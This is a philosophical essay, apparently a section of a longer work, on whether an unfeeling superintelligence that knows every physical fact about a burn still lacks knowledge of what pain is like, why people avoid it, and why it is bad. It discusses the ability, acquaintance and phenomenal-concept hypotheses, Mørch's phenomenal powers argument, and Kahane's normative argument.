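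Her objection seems weaker against the superintelligence. Cath (2024), in *Knowing what it is like and the three "Rs"*, distinguishes imagining that an experience has certain features from imagining the experience itself, which brings something of it back to mind. Mary can at least attempt to imagine the experience itself, since she has other experiences to draw on. The superintelligence can suppose that the burn is worse than a pinprick and better than a kidney stone, but it has no imagery. If it called up even a faint likeness of a burn, it would be having an experience. Imagining a burn in this sense is therefore the one ability on Lewis's list that it cannot exercise while remaining unfeeling, as the argument requires.

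The superintelligence might have the ability to imagine a burn without ever using it, but then it is doubtful whether it would know what a burn is like. The philosopher Earl Conee described a woman, Martha, who can visualise any shade between two shades she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, and someone tells her that it is midway between burgundy and fire red. She can now imagine cherry red whenever she likes, but Conee held that until she imagines it, she does not know what it is like to see it. Similarly, a superintelligence that had a routine for imagining burns but never ran it would seem not to know what a burn is like.

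### Knowing what pain is like without the abilities

Other cases suggest that someone can have the knowledge without the abilities. Conee and Torin Alter both describe a person who cannot imagine colours but is staring at something green. Surely this person knows, for the moment, what seeing green is like. Cath quotes the philosopher Barbara Montero, who remembers that her labour pains hurt but says "I can't remember what they felt like". She presumably knew at the time. A defender of the ability hypothesis can say that she had the abilities during labour and lost them soon afterwards. Coleman finds that reply plausible enough to leave such cases undecided, since each side only reports a different intuition.

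An objection by Brian Loar, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, does not depend on such intuitions. People can express what they know about the feel of pain in a conditional, such as "If burns feel like that, children should stay away from stoves". The first half of this sentence has to be something that could be true or false, which an ability cannot be, so it is hard to see how the knowledge expressed there could be only an ability.

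Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, to know how to do something is to know, of some way of doing it, that it is a way to do it, and to know this under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly a way of thinking suited to action. If they are right, someone who knows how to imagine a burn knows a truth. Yuri Cath replied that Mary might already have known the same truth in a theoretical way, so that she learns no new proposition. This reply lets physicalists answer the knowledge argument, but it turns the ability hypothesis into something like the view that she comes to know an old fact in a new way.

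Coleman's own objection is that even if Mary gains only abilities, it does not follow that she learns no fact. Defenders of the hypothesis support that inference with comparisons. Mellor compared what Mary learns to riding a bicycle, Lewis to using chopsticks, and Nemirow to wiggling one's ears. Nobody can learn these things from books, and nobody thinks they involve mysterious facts. Coleman argues that books are not enough because these abilities rest on knowing what certain sensations are like. New cyclists fall off because they do not yet know how it feels to be balanced or to topple. They learn by matching those feelings to what the bicycle is doing, until they no longer need to look. Someone learning to use chopsticks similarly learns how the sticks feel when they sit properly in the hand. The abilities thus depend on the kind of knowledge they were supposed to explain. If it is knowledge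 of a fact, then cyclists learn a fact too, and the comparison cannot show that Mary learns none.

Coleman considers a robot that rides a bicycle without feeling anything, but sets it aside because the question was what Mary, a human being, gains. The robot is more relevant to the superintelligence, because it suggests that a machine can learn to cycle, and probably to recognize and predict things, without the sensations people rely on. The example doesn't show that a machine could imagine how a burn feels, because nobody can do that without some experience.

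Lewis could resist Coleman on one point. He agreed that experience produces the abilities, and said that Vegemite has a special power to produce them. A cyclist may likewise need to have sensations of balance without first needing to know what they are like. If having them is enough, the ability does not rest on prior knowledge. Still, Coleman seems right that calling something an ability does not show that no fact comes with it. The cook can now make the fifty-pound refusal, but may be able to do so because of something the cook has learned.

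### Meeting pain and knowing truths about it

On Conee's acquaintance hypothesis, Mary becomes acquainted with a quality of experience, which is a different kind of knowledge from knowing truths or having abilities. Similarly, someone who had read every book about Lisbon might still not know Lisbon. Conee held that knowing a thing in this sense requires being aware of it in the most direct way possible, which for a quality of experience means experiencing it. On his view such qualities are physical properties, so Mary could know in her room that other people's experiences have them, even though she had never experienced them herself.

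The superintelligence would then know that the cook's experience hurts, how much it hurts, and which physical property the hurting is. It would know every truth about the burn. It would be like a biographer who knows more about a man than his wife does but has never met him.

Pitt, in *Acquaintance and Phenomenal Concepts*, goes further and holds that knowing what an experience is like just is having it, and requires no thought. Someone who eats sea urchin without knowing what it is still knows what it tastes like. By the same reasoning, a newborn baby that touches a hot stove knows what a burn is like, although it has no concept of burns or stoves. Pitt rejects the ability hypothesis, which he regards as an attempt to reduce experiences to their effects.

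Grzankowski and Tye, in *What Acquaintance Teaches*, accept that there is knowledge by acquaintance but think it isn't enough for knowing what an experience is like. A quick whiff of skunk is enough to know the smell, and learning more facts about the smell does not make one know it any better. Knowing a person usually takes more than a glance, and sitting silently opposite them for hours would not help much. But Grzankowski and Tye say that to know what seeing red is like, one must know an answer to the question "What is it like to see red?" Someone could look at red while thinking of something else, or take it for green, and so not know any answer. They also point out that knowing the hurting sensation differs from knowing what pain is, even if pain is the hurting sensation.

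Grzankowski and Tye draw their positive view from an odd case. Mary has worn lenses that block colour since birth. They dissolve, she sees red, and a device records her brain while she thinks how amazing the experience is. Doctors then fit new lenses and erase the memory. Later she watches the recording, mistakes the person on the screen for a friend, hears her call the experience amazing, and agrees. Mary has the same thought about the same experience on both occasions, but she knows what seeing red is like only on the first. Grzankowski and Tye conclude that the difference lies in the basis of the thought, which was first her own acquaintance with red and later someone's testimony.

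On this view, the cook and the machine both know that burns are excruciating, but they have different reasons for thinking so. The cook's reason is the burn, and the machine's is what cooks say and what happens in their brains. The machine lacks the cook's reason and can't get it through further study.

Knowledge of what a pain is like has to outlast the pain, since people know what a burn is like while they are comfortably asleep. Grzankowski and Tye use Lewis's abilities to explain this. One of them had recently tasted Marmite and still knew the taste, because he could recall it, imagine it and expect to identify it. On their account, people who lose these abilities lose the acquaintance. Conee had suggested something similar, and Cath has developed it. Cath also suggests that the rival accounts may each be partly right, because "knowing what a migraine is like" can mean either knowing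 a truth that answers the question of what a migraine is like or knowing the migraine itself. Acquaintance might explain how one knows a migraine while having it, abilities how one goes on knowing it, and knowledge of truths how one can answer the question. If so, an account of what the superintelligence lacks need not choose between them.

Dualists, however, can accept most of this. Gertler, in *Acquaintance, Parsimony, and Epiphenomenalism*, observes that some physicalists and most dualists explain Mary's discovery by acquaintance, but disagree about whether the gap in her knowledge shows that some facts are not physical. A dualist can say that feeling how a burn hurts enables someone to learn a further truth, that other people's burns hurt in that way. Gertler has also argued that physicalists cannot explain why having an experience should be the most direct way of knowing it. One can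 normally study a physical property just as well without having it. Having a kidney stone does not give a doctor more direct knowledge of kidney stones than a colleague gets from a good scanner, except of how they feel.

### An old fact under a new concept

Many physicalists find it hard to deny that Mary learns a truth, so they prefer to say she learns a truth about a fact she already knew. Someone can know that a glass contains water without knowing that it contains H2O, although water is H2O. A pupil who learns the chemistry has a new thought about the same liquid. In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, Chalmers describes materialist views of this kind, on which Mary gains factual knowledge of "an old fact known in a new way".

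Suppose the hurtfulness of the cook's burn is a certain pattern of activity in the cook's brain. The superintelligence knows the pattern is there, and the cook thinks "It feels like this". On the view in question, the same fact makes both thoughts true. The superintelligence cannot have the cook's thought because it lacks the phenomenal concept that the thought contains.

The comparison with water is imperfect. Someone who knew everything about H2O, including that it falls as rain and fills the lakes, could work out that it is water, as in Jackson's example of temperature. But the superintelligence is supposed to be unable to work out from the pattern what the burn is like. Defenders therefore hold that phenomenal and physical concepts are independent, so that no amount of reasoning will reveal that they pick out the same thing. They also hold that a complete physical account can explain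 what it is to have a phenomenal concept, though they disagree about how such a concept works.

David Papineau and Katalin Balog developed a *quotational* account. A writer can refer to a word by putting it in quotation marks, which display the word itself. Similarly, a person can think about a kind of experience by using an example of it, present or imagined, to stand for the whole kind. The cook can summon up a faint version of the burn and think "that". On this account, the superintelligence cannot form the concept, however much it knows about the cook's brain, because it has no burn to display. Pitt objects that a thought can no more contain a colour or a pain than a sound can contain a smell. His argument depends on the claim that thinking is a distinct kind of experience with its own feel, which he admits is contentious. But Papineau later gave up the quotational account and treated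 phenomenal concepts as a special case of the concepts people use in perception.

Loar thought that phenomenal concepts are *recognitional*. To have the concept of a burn's feel is to be able to recognise that feel when one has it. The feel triggers the concept, which refers to it directly rather than through a description such as "the feeling that burns cause". Pitt compares this to perfect pitch, where hearing middle C immediately brings the note to mind as middle C. He denies that people with perfect pitch have a different concept of middle C from everyone else. Others object that if pain merely triggers the concept, the account leaves out how pain is present to the mind of someone thinking about it. The detector that engineers might install in the superintelligence seems to raise the same worry. It would respond to a burn reliably and directly, but until the first burn, nothing in the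 machine would resemble the cook's understanding of "that feeling".

In his *indexical* account, John Perry compares Mary's discovery to learning that today is Sunday. What words such as "today", "here" and "this" refer to depends on who uses them and when, and knowing how to use them goes beyond knowing impersonal facts. Howell retells the story of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac wandering in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he can't learn from any book that *he* is Lingens or that *this* is the aisle he has just read about. When he finds out, nobody concludes that the world contains a non-physical fact about him. If Mary's thought "So seeing red is like this" is similar, it doesn't refute physicalism either.

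This account fits the superintelligence badly. The machine can look at a live scan of the cook's brain and correctly think "This is the pain". If pains are physical events, it has then referred directly to one. Grzankowski and Tye describe Mary doing the same with a recording of her own brain while still wishing she knew what the experience was like. They reply to the possible requirement that the experience be one's own and current by noting that nobody would then know what pineapple tastes like between meals. Howell adds that ordinary indexical knowledge soon stops being useful. Knowing "It is now five o'clock" is no help a few minutes later, whereas what the cook has learned about burns will be just as useful next week.

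### Whether the machine has the concept already

Even if one of these accounts works, critics ask how two concepts can pick out one thing without the thinker knowing it. Ordinarily, the concepts do this through two different properties. The ancients thought of Venus as the morning star and as the evening star because they knew it by its appearance at two different times. If the cook thinks of the brain pattern through its hurtfulness and the superintelligence thinks of it through its firing rates, hurtfulness looks like a further property, which the physicalist still has to explain. Loar's claim that phenomenal concepts refer directly was meant to avoid this problem. Whether it does depends on whether a thinker can also learn something about a thing from a concept that refers to it directly, as the cook seems to.

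Derek Ball and Michael Tye deny that there are phenomenal concepts, meaning concepts that someone can have only after having the relevant experience. They rely on Tyler Burge's example of a patient who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The patient is wrong, since arthritis affects only joints, but he still has the concept of arthritis. He means by the word what doctors mean, and will normally accept correction. Mary, who talks about colours with her friends, can have colour concepts in the same way. The superintelligence has presumably read every medical record in which someone described a burn, so it can mean by "hurts" what those patients meant.

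Alter replies that Mary possesses these concepts but has not mastered them, and that mastering them requires experience. This seems a reasonable description of the superintelligence, which would defer to the cook about whether the new dressing hurts more than the old one, at least until it had checked the scan. Grzankowski and Tye object that mastery would not increase Mary's knowledge, since she would only come to master a fact she already knew. They also doubt that possessing a concept comes in degrees. If they are right, the superintelligence can think every thought about pain that the cook can, and the difference between them must be that the cook's thoughts are based on acquaintance with pain.

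### Howell's case that acquaintance does the work

Howell argues that every plausible reply to the knowledge argument leads back to acquaintance if it concedes that Mary gains something. He begins with the *ignorance conjecture*, which holds that anyone who fails to know that two things are the same must be ignorant of some matter of fact. Lois Lane does not know that Clark Kent is Superman because, among other things, she does not know what he does in telephone booths. Mary is not ignorant in that way, since she knows everything that can be learned without the experience. A physicalist who says that she learned an old fact in a new way therefore has to explain how there could be a second way of knowing it, one that she had missed.

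Being in the state she had studied does not by itself explain why Mary seems to learn something. Howell gives her a twin brother, Mark, who knows everything about the pancreas, including how a chemical called xtose affects its lining. A colleague puts some xtose in his cereal as a joke. Mark is surprised to hear of it, but he learns nothing about the process from having it happen inside him. Defenders of the view need to explain why it should be different when Mary sees red, or when engineers give the superintelligence its first burn.

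Howell thinks phenomenal concepts do not answer this question, because one can ask whether Mary knew all about those concepts too. If she did, it is unclear why using one should teach her anything. If she did not, then a person can understand something about the concepts, or the experiences they represent, only by undergoing the experience, which is what defenders of acquaintance say. An indexical account faces the same difficulty, since it needs an inner "this" that picks out a feeling without any description, and that seems to amount to acquaintance. The ability hypothesis also needs acquaintance, to explain why recognising pain by introspection differs from recognising it on a scan.

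Howell concludes that no objective theory can be complete, where an objective theory is one that people can fully understand without being in the states it describes. He does not conclude that physicalism is false, because he thinks the argument would work equally well against a dualist who filled the room with textbooks about a ghostly substance. He recommends considering "subjective physicalism", on which everything is physical but some physical states can be fully understood only by those who have been in them. He writes that even God would not fully understand someone's experience of red without having one.

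He also imagines people who can sight-read neuroscience, as some musicians hear a tune in their heads when they look at a score. A superintelligence built like that would feel a burn whenever it read a detailed enough description of one. It would then know what the cook's pain was like but, like RoboMary, would not have deduced it.

Nemirow and Lewis need not accept the whole argument. They can say that doing something by a new method is a new skill, and that a theory is no less complete for failing to teach skills, just as a theory of balance can be complete without enabling its readers to balance. Howell replies that even know-how adds to a person's understanding of the experience, so an objective theory still leaves something out. That seems right about pain, since people ordinarily say that someone who has never been hurt does not fully understand it. If so, denying FACT does not show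 that the superintelligence's understanding is complete, because it could know all the facts about the burn and still understand it less well than the cook does.

### If the badness belongs to the pain itself

None of these views is about value, but they have different implications for BADNESS. Suppose the burn is bad because of how it feels, not only because it damages the hand or because the cook wants it to stop.

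On the ability hypothesis, no fact about the burn can be learned only by feeling it. Tye noted in the hypothesis's defense that experience may well teach people truths, as long as those truths can also be learned in other ways. If it is a fact that the burn is bad, people may usually discover it by imagining a hand on the stove, but the superintelligence could in principle learn it another way. It would lack only the imaginative experiment that leads the cook to refuse the fifty pounds.

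A defender of acquaintance can say that the superintelligence knows that the burn is bad but is not acquainted with its badness. Whether feeling pain acquaints people with its value is a separate and disputed question. Even if it does, Grzankowski and Tye's distinction between knowing the hurting sensation and knowing what pain is suggests that being acquainted with something bad is not enough to know that it is bad. The cook would also have to think that the burn is bad, on the basis of feeling it.

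Phenomenal concepts lead to the stranger result that the superintelligence may know the fact that makes the burn bad, in more detail than anyone ever has, and still not see it as bad. This follows if the hurtfulness of the burn is what makes it bad and is itself a pattern of brain activity, which the superintelligence already knows about. Similarly, a thirsty traveller may know from the label that a flask contains H2O but, not knowing that H2O is water, fail to realise that it is worth drinking.

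Someone can help the traveller with one sentence, and the cook can likewise tell the superintelligence that the pattern is the one that hurts, and that hurting is bad. If Ball and Tye are right about concepts, the superintelligence understands this and can conclude that the pattern is bad. If they are wrong, it can still accept what the cook says, much as a person who sees no colours accepts that the top traffic light is red. It would then believe that the burn is bad and know which fact makes it bad, but it could not see why that fact should matter.

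## The view that it lacks a fact about how pain feels

A defender of FACT has to identify a truth about the burn that the cook knows and that the unfeeling superintelligence does not know under any description. Pain is a better example than colour for this purpose, because people who feel pain apparently learn why everyone tries to get away from it. People learn how red looks by seeing it, but that does not seem to explain anything.

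### Learning which experience other people have

The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin, in *What Mary Couldn't Know*, thinks that Jackson's story treats two things that Mary gains as one. She separates them by imagining Marianna, who also grew up in black and white surroundings. Experimenters fill Marianna's house with walls and furniture of every colour, but they do not teach her the colours' names or let her see leaves, ripe tomatoes, the sky or anything else whose colour she has heard about. Then they show her a blue, a red, a green and a yellow slide and ask which colour other people see when they look at the sky. Marianna has heard that the sky is beautiful on a summer day, so she picks the red slide, whose beauty impresses her most.

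Marianna still believes what everyone told her, that the sky looks blue. In another sense, she wrongly believes that it looks red. Before she saw colours, she could not have considered how the sky looks in this second sense, and she learns the right answer only when she goes outside. Seeing the sky rules out three of the four possibilities she was considering, although Lewis denied that learning what an experience is like rules out any. She does not learn how to imagine or remember blue when she goes outside, since she could already do both.

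Engineers could do something similar with the superintelligence by giving it the capacity to feel and then producing a burn, a cramp, a toothache and a sting in it without saying which was which. It could then wonder which of these the cook had felt. Unlike Marianna, it would soon know, because it could use its physical knowledge to compare what was happening inside it with a scan of the cook. But before it had any sensations, that knowledge could not have enabled it to ask the question, or even to guess wrongly how the cook's burn felt.

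Nida-Rümelin does not think this is enough to refute physicalism, because the argument needs a further premise to get from new knowledge to non-physical facts. An amnesiac such as Lingens, for example, learns something when he finds out who he is, but arguably not a new fact. She finds it harder to say the same about experience, because feeling a certain way and being in a certain brain state would then have to be the same property, and it is unclear what would make them the same. Her version of the argument gives good reason to think that what the superintelligence lacks can be true or false, but leaves open whether it already knows the same fact in physical terms.

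### Why people try to avoid pain

The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, offers an argument meant to rule that out. She supposes that Mary has congenital insensitivity to pain, a condition in which people never feel bodily pain. Mary learns every physical fact about pain, cures herself, and then burns her hand. She discovers what pain is like, but according to Mørch she also thinks, "I now understand why people try to avoid it." Mørch's argument, slightly reworded, is:

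1. People can know all physical facts without having any particular experience.
2. There are some explanatory facts that people cannot know without experience.
3. Therefore, some facts are not physical.

Few philosophers dispute the first premise. To support the second, Mørch says that knowing how pain feels gives people an ultimate explanation of a regularity in behaviour and lets them predict it without induction (generalising from repeated observations). She claims that physical knowledge does neither, and that any knowledge that does both must be of explanatory facts.

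She calls an explanation *ultimate* if it leaves nobody asking "But why is that so?", because it ends in something necessary or self-explanatory. Mathematical proofs from self-evident axioms may be examples. She thinks physics has none. Physiologists can explain how nerves behave by appealing to chemistry, and chemists can appeal to physics, but physicists asked why the fundamental laws hold can only say that they just do, or that nobody knows. String theory might one day explain today's laws, but its own laws would then have no explanation. Cosmologists easily describe universes with different laws, so nothing in physics seems to make the actual ones necessary.

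According to Mørch, pain explains why people who feel it try to avoid it unless another motive interferes. People clean their wounds, accept punishments they think they deserve, and sometimes pursue pain for the pleasure that comes with it, but nobody seems to seek pain for no reason. Avoiding pain does not seem to depend on thinking it is dangerous, since people take painkillers for headaches they know are harmless. Mørch uses "trying" to mean a mental effort, which can fail, so someone who is paralysed and does not know it can still try to pull a hand away.

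People try to avoid pain because of how it feels, and anyone who has been burnt knows how it feels. Mørch thinks that once Mary knows this too, she will not ask why that feeling should make people avoid pain. If she did, she could answer by attending to the pain again.

To show that people can make the prediction without induction, Mørch describes Maya, who has also never felt pain but is far less educated than Mary. Maya has heard of a bodily state called pain, but not that anyone avoids it. Then she steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya can tell from this one experience that she and everyone else will try to avoid the feeling in future. Scientists sometimes generalise from a single experiment too, but only because they have earlier evidence that nothing interfered with it. Maya needs no such evidence, since only her own motives could interfere, and she can notice those directly.

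In another version of the story, Maya touches an electrified wire and is so curious about pain that she endures it until the current stops. She never observes herself trying to avoid the pain, yet she seems able to tell that she would have tried if she had been less curious. Mørch adds in *Phenomenal Powers* that if Maya suddenly felt hungry at the same moment, she would not mistake the hunger for an effect of the pain.

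### Whether pain could attract people

The argument depends on whether anyone can conceive of pain having different effects. Mørch concedes that it is possible to conceive of a world where people just happen to pursue pain whenever they feel it, where a law of nature makes them do so, or where pain has no effects at all, as Jackson thought possible in 1982. But she thinks nobody can conceive of pain making people pursue it because of how it feels. She therefore claims only that if pain has some effect because of how it feels, that effect is to make people try to avoid it.

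This may sound like a truism, so she compares it with a claim about billiard balls. Even if billiard balls have some power to affect each other, one can still conceive of them passing through or jumping over each other when they meet. With pain, knowing how it feels and assuming that the feeling has some power seems to be enough to say which power it is.

Mørch thinks the connection between pain and avoidance seems necessary even when one thinks of pain only as what feels like this. If "pain" meant "whatever people avoid", the connection would be true by definition. Someone might reply that solid objects cannot pass through each other either. Mørch answers that this is true by definition if "solid" means "unable to pass through other solid things". If "solid" means something else, such as having a certain look or feel, one can conceive of solid objects passing through each other.

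So far the claim is only that if pain has a power, one can see what the power is. To conclude that pain has this power, Mørch argues that people get the idea that it does from being in pain, not from making it up. The idea is therefore an appearance, like the appearance that there is a table in the room, and people should trust appearances unless they have a reason not to.

### What a perfect predictor would gain

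The superintelligence is a harder test than Maya because it already knows everything she predicts, including which cooks will go near a stove tomorrow. If engineers gave it a burn, it would not have to correct any of its forecasts. Maya's prediction is impressive because she makes it from so little evidence. The superintelligence already has all the evidence, so if it gains anything from the burn, it must be a better explanation.

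The superintelligence can already explain what the cook does in terms of nerves, chemistry and physics, but that explanation ends at laws it cannot explain. If Mørch is right, the cook can explain a small part of the same behaviour without relying on any unexplained law. That part is the connection between the pain and the cook's attempts to end it, such as running cold water over the hand. The feeling does not explain why the hand jerks back, because that reflex happens before the cook has tried to do anything. Nor does it explain why heat on the skin hurts, or why an effort to move an arm moves the arm.

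It may be hard to see what there is to know about this connection beyond that it holds. Feigl, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, borrows Eddington's question of what someone with no sense of humour could know about the effects of jokes. Such a person might learn to predict every laugh in a theatre. They would know that a line gets a laugh and that it gets none with two words swapped, but they would not see why.

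The superintelligence might likewise describe a creature whose pains attract it and see nothing wrong, unless it had defined pain as something that repels. The cook would find the description absurd. If Mørch is right, such a creature is impossible, and the superintelligence is ignorant of something the cook recognizes, even if this ignorance never leads it to a false prediction.

The difference might matter in unusual cases. Suppose explorers find an animal with no nerves and somehow know that it has a feeling exactly like a burn. The cook could say at once that the animal will try to end the feeling. The superintelligence would have to generalise from the creatures it had studied. It would probably reach the same conclusion, so the cook's only advantage would be a better reason for it.

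If the superintelligence can explain the cook's every movement physically, how could pain have such a power? Mørch thinks Russellian monism offers the most natural answer. On this view, physics describes only structure, meaning how things relate to each other, and the things that have this structure are experiences or something much like them. The cook's pain would then be what a certain pattern of brain activity is in itself, and its power would underlie the physical laws instead of competing with them. The superintelligence would know the whole pattern but not what it was a pattern of. In *The Phenomenal Powers View and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Mørch also defends a version on which all causal powers belong to experiences. In that case even an unfeeling machine would consist of parts that have experiences, though the machine as a whole might have none.

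### Pain that does not bother people

Some real cases seem to contradict the claim that people always try to avoid pain unless another motive interferes. In 1928 the psychiatrists Erwin Stengel and Paul Schilder discovered pain asymbolia, a very rare condition caused by strokes and brain tumours. They and their successors pinched and pricked patients, gave them electric shocks, and put their hands in hot and cold water. The philosopher David Bain reports in *When Pain Isn't Painful* (The Philosophers' Magazine) that the patients said they felt pain but it did not bother them. They did not wince or pull away.

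When these patients said they were in pain, they presumably knew what the word meant, because they had felt normal pains before they fell ill. One could still deny that they were in pain by appealing to a definition that many scientists and clinicians accept. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain*, it says that pain is always unpleasant and that an experience that resembles pain but isn't unpleasant should not be called pain. But no test could show that the patients were wrong. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (Love, 2026) notes that no biomarker can prove or disprove another person's pain and that self-report remains the gold standard.

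Nikola Grahek gave what Mørch calls the standard analysis. He believed the patients and concluded that ordinary pain, which seems to be a single feeling, has two components: the sensation of pain and a feeling of unpleasantness "defying any further sensory specification". Asymbolic patients have the sensation but not the unpleasantness. Other people have reportedly felt something unpleasant but could not describe it any further. Mørch compares pain with flavour, which seems to be one thing until a cold takes away the sense of smell and leaves only taste.

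Bain discusses several other interpretations. Some people who have had a lobotomy say their chronic pain no longer bothers them, but they still react normally to pinpricks, so they probably still find pain unpleasant and only worry about it less. Asymbolic patients do not react to pinpricks, so they must have lost more than worry. Perhaps they still find pain unpleasant but no longer want to avoid unpleasant experiences. This possibility would be the most damaging for Mørch, because their pain would still be unpleasant but would no longer motivate them. Bain rejects it because the patients talk as if their pain is not unpleasant at all.

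Colin Klein has suggested that asymbolic patients no longer care about their bodies. That would explain why one of them recognised a truck's horn but did not get out of the way. It would not explain why they put up with pain, if the pain is unpleasant. People with allodynia, for whom a light touch can be agonising, pull away from it even when they know it is harmless.

Bain therefore combines Klein's suggestion with *evaluativism*, the view that pain is unpleasant because it represents damage to the body as bad for the person. Patients who did not care about their bodies would not experience the damage as bad, so their pain would not be unpleasant. Frédérique de Vignemont objects that people who feel that one of their limbs is not their own sometimes seem not to care about the limb, yet can have unpleasant pains in it.

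Mørch accepts Grahek's analysis and restricts her claim to unpleasant pain. If "unpleasant" only meant "such that people try to avoid it", her argument would fail, because the superintelligence knows that people try to avoid such pain. She therefore needs unpleasantness to be a feeling. David Armstrong held that a pain is unpleasant just in that the person wants it to stop for its own sake. If he was right, the superintelligence knows what unpleasantness is. Asymbolia suggests that something can go missing from pain, but it does not settle whether unpleasantness is a feeling, because the patients might behave in the same way whether they had lost a feeling, a desire or an evaluation.

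If Mørch is right about unpleasantness, it matters which pain the engineers give the superintelligence. If they gave it pain that isn't unpleasant, like an asymbolic patient's, it would learn part of what a burn feels like but still not understand why the cook avoids stoves. It would need an unpleasant experience to understand that.

Meditation might be another counterexample, since some Buddhist teachings suggest that people can learn to feel pain without any aversion to it. Mørch replies that meditation may change the pain itself, reduce the aversion without removing it, or produce a bliss that almost masks the pain. She admits that her view would be false if someone felt an entirely normal pain and had no inclination to avoid it. But meditators probably disagree about whether this happens, and she does not think their reports are reliable enough to decide the question.

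### Where the sense of self-evidence comes from

A physicalist might say that Mary and Maya only gain abilities. Lewis counted predicting one's own behaviour among the abilities that experience provides. Mørch allows that evolution might have given people an ability like Maya's. Infants seem to expect that objects will not affect each other at a distance, and people might similarly have an innate expectation that pain will be followed by avoidance. But she thinks this would explain only the prediction, and not why the connection between pain and avoidance seems both intelligible and impossible to break. By contrast, when people reflect on their expectation about objects, they find no reason it must be true, and they can conceive of exceptions.

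Mørch does not think that phenomenal concepts account for why pain seems to explain avoidance, either. If people think about pain by calling up a copy of it, the thought might seem new, but it would not seem to explain anything. Concepts like "I" and "this" are more promising. John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper who was making a mess, until he realised that he was that shopper. That realisation explains why he stopped searching and dealt with the torn sack in his cart, but only because he also wanted not to make a mess. One can still ask why people act on what they want. Mørch thinks that pain explains avoidance without any additional desire.

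Physicalists can make better use of evolution than this. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers calls the problem of explaining why people think consciousness is hard to explain the "meta-problem". According to *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, some physicalists hope to explain physically why people find a gap, even without a straightforward physical explanation of consciousness. They could try the same approach with the sense that pain explains avoidance. An animal that needed a reason to leave a fire might leave too late, so natural selection would favour animals that pain drives away directly. When such animals became able to reflect, they might feel that their avoidance needed no further explanation.

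This works better when combined with the idea that people think about pain by calling up a copy of it. If the copy has some of pain's effects, anyone who tries to imagine a burn being attractive because of how it feels will begin to recoil from it. Imagining an object that moves before anything touches it causes no such recoil. The physicalist can therefore explain why the connection between pain and avoidance seems so much harder to break than other innate expectations. Mørch observes that the connection seems clearer the more vividly one imagines the pain, and takes this as evidence that it comes from the feeling and not from a definition. But a more vivid copy would also produce a stronger recoil, so the physicalist would expect the same result.

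Mørch warns that people who dismissed appearances without good reason would end up doubting the external world. But a plausible account of why this appearance would arise even if it were false is a good reason for caution. The cook would apparently feel the same sense of understanding whether or not there was anything to understand. The superintelligence could work out exactly why the cook feels it, but that would not refute Mørch, because the superintelligence has never had the experience that is supposed to reveal the connection.

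Mørch also argues from evolution. In *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, she asks why pain goes with suffocation, hunger and burning, and pleasure with eating and breathing. If pain had attracted animals, natural selection could have made eating painful. It seems remarkably lucky that this did not happen, unless pain could only have repelled them. Physicalists can reply that no luck was needed if pain is the brain process that makes animals avoid harm. But this reply assumes that pain is a physical process, which the knowledge argument disputes.

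Goff also rejects physicalism, but he does not share Mørch's intuition. He finds it conceivable that pain could make creatures pursue it because of its own nature. He agrees that such creatures are absurd in some way, but thinks this is because they are irrational. By contrast, people find nothing absurd about a creature that sees red where others see green, although its colour experiences presumably have as much causal power as pain does. Mørch replies that supposing pain is not bad does not make it easier to conceive of pain attracting people. This reply is incomplete, because people can suppose that pain is not bad without losing their sense of what is rational. If Goff is right, feeling a burn might show the superintelligence why the cook should try to avoid pain, but it would not show why the cook actually does so.

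## The view that it lacks the fact that pain is bad

Goff thinks that a creature could pursue pain because of how it feels, but that doing so would be irrational. One might add that such a creature has missed the fact that pain is bad. The philosopher Guy Kahane has argued that people learn this when they first feel pain. If he is right, the unfeeling superintelligence lacks a fact about value as well as a fact about experience, and BADNESS is true.

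### Learning why pain is bad

Kahane (2009) modelled his argument in *Feeling pain for the very first time* on Jackson's. He argued that an agent who feels pain for the first time gains new normative knowledge, meaning knowledge of what is good or bad or of what there is reason to do. According to Mørch, he holds that the agent learns what pain is like and also why it is bad and why people should not inflict it on each other.

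Kahane's agent may have heard long before that pain is bad, but after feeling pain for the first time, the agent sees what makes it bad. The superintelligence has certainly heard that pain is bad, and perhaps it could take people's word for it. But someone who accepts a claim on another person's word often can't see why it is true, as when a child believes that a nasty medicine is good for her.

The superintelligence already understands some of what is bad about burns. Mitchell's *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?* gives the example of a torturer drilling into someone's tooth. This is bad for the victim because it damages the tooth and causes fear and anxiety. Mitchell thinks the unpleasant pain is arguably also bad for the victim non-instrumentally, that is, apart from anything it leads to. The superintelligence can list the instrumental harms of the cook's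 burn, such as a blister, an infection and a week without wages. Suppose the hand heals overnight and the cook forgets the burn. Most people would say something bad still happened to the cook, and the superintelligence seems unable to understand this part of what is bad about burns.

Jackson insists that Mary learns about other people, which also helps Kahane. When Kahane's agent learns that her own pain is bad, she also seems to learn something about the pains other people had been having all along, and about what was wrong with causing them. If she learned only that her own pain was bad, an opponent could say there had been nothing for her to know until she had a pain.

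### Reasons that depend on what an agent already wants

Kahane directed his argument at internalism about practical reason, the view that a fact gives someone a reason to act only if it is suitably connected to that person's motives. On this view, rain gives someone a reason to carry an umbrella if they want to stay dry, but not if they enjoy getting wet. If internalism is true, a superintelligence whose only goal is to count grains of sand has a reason to prevent the cook's burn only if the burn would interfere with the counting.

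Kahane thinks that internalists cannot explain what his agent learns. One can fill in the steps as follows:

1. Before her first pain, the agent can know all her own motives and everything that would satisfy or frustrate them.
2. If internalism is true, she can work out from this everything she has reason to do.
3. When she first feels pain, she learns of a reason that she could not have worked out before.
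4. Therefore, internalism is false.

An internalist will probably reject the third step. Pain gives the agent a new motive, because she wants it to stop, and that motive gives her a new reason. A man who takes up fishing gains a reason to buy bait, but nobody thinks he had this reason all along without knowing it.

But pain does not seem to be like fishing. Suppose the agent turned down an anaesthetic last week because she could not see the point of it. After the operation she would probably say that she had a good reason to accept it but didn't know it. An internalist can allow for this by counting the motives she would have had if fully informed. But being fully informed then has to include knowing how pain feels, which she could not have learned from any description. The internalist has therefore conceded that she learned something that bears on her reasons. The remaining dispute is whether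 she would want to avoid pain because it is bad, or whether it is bad because she would want to avoid it.

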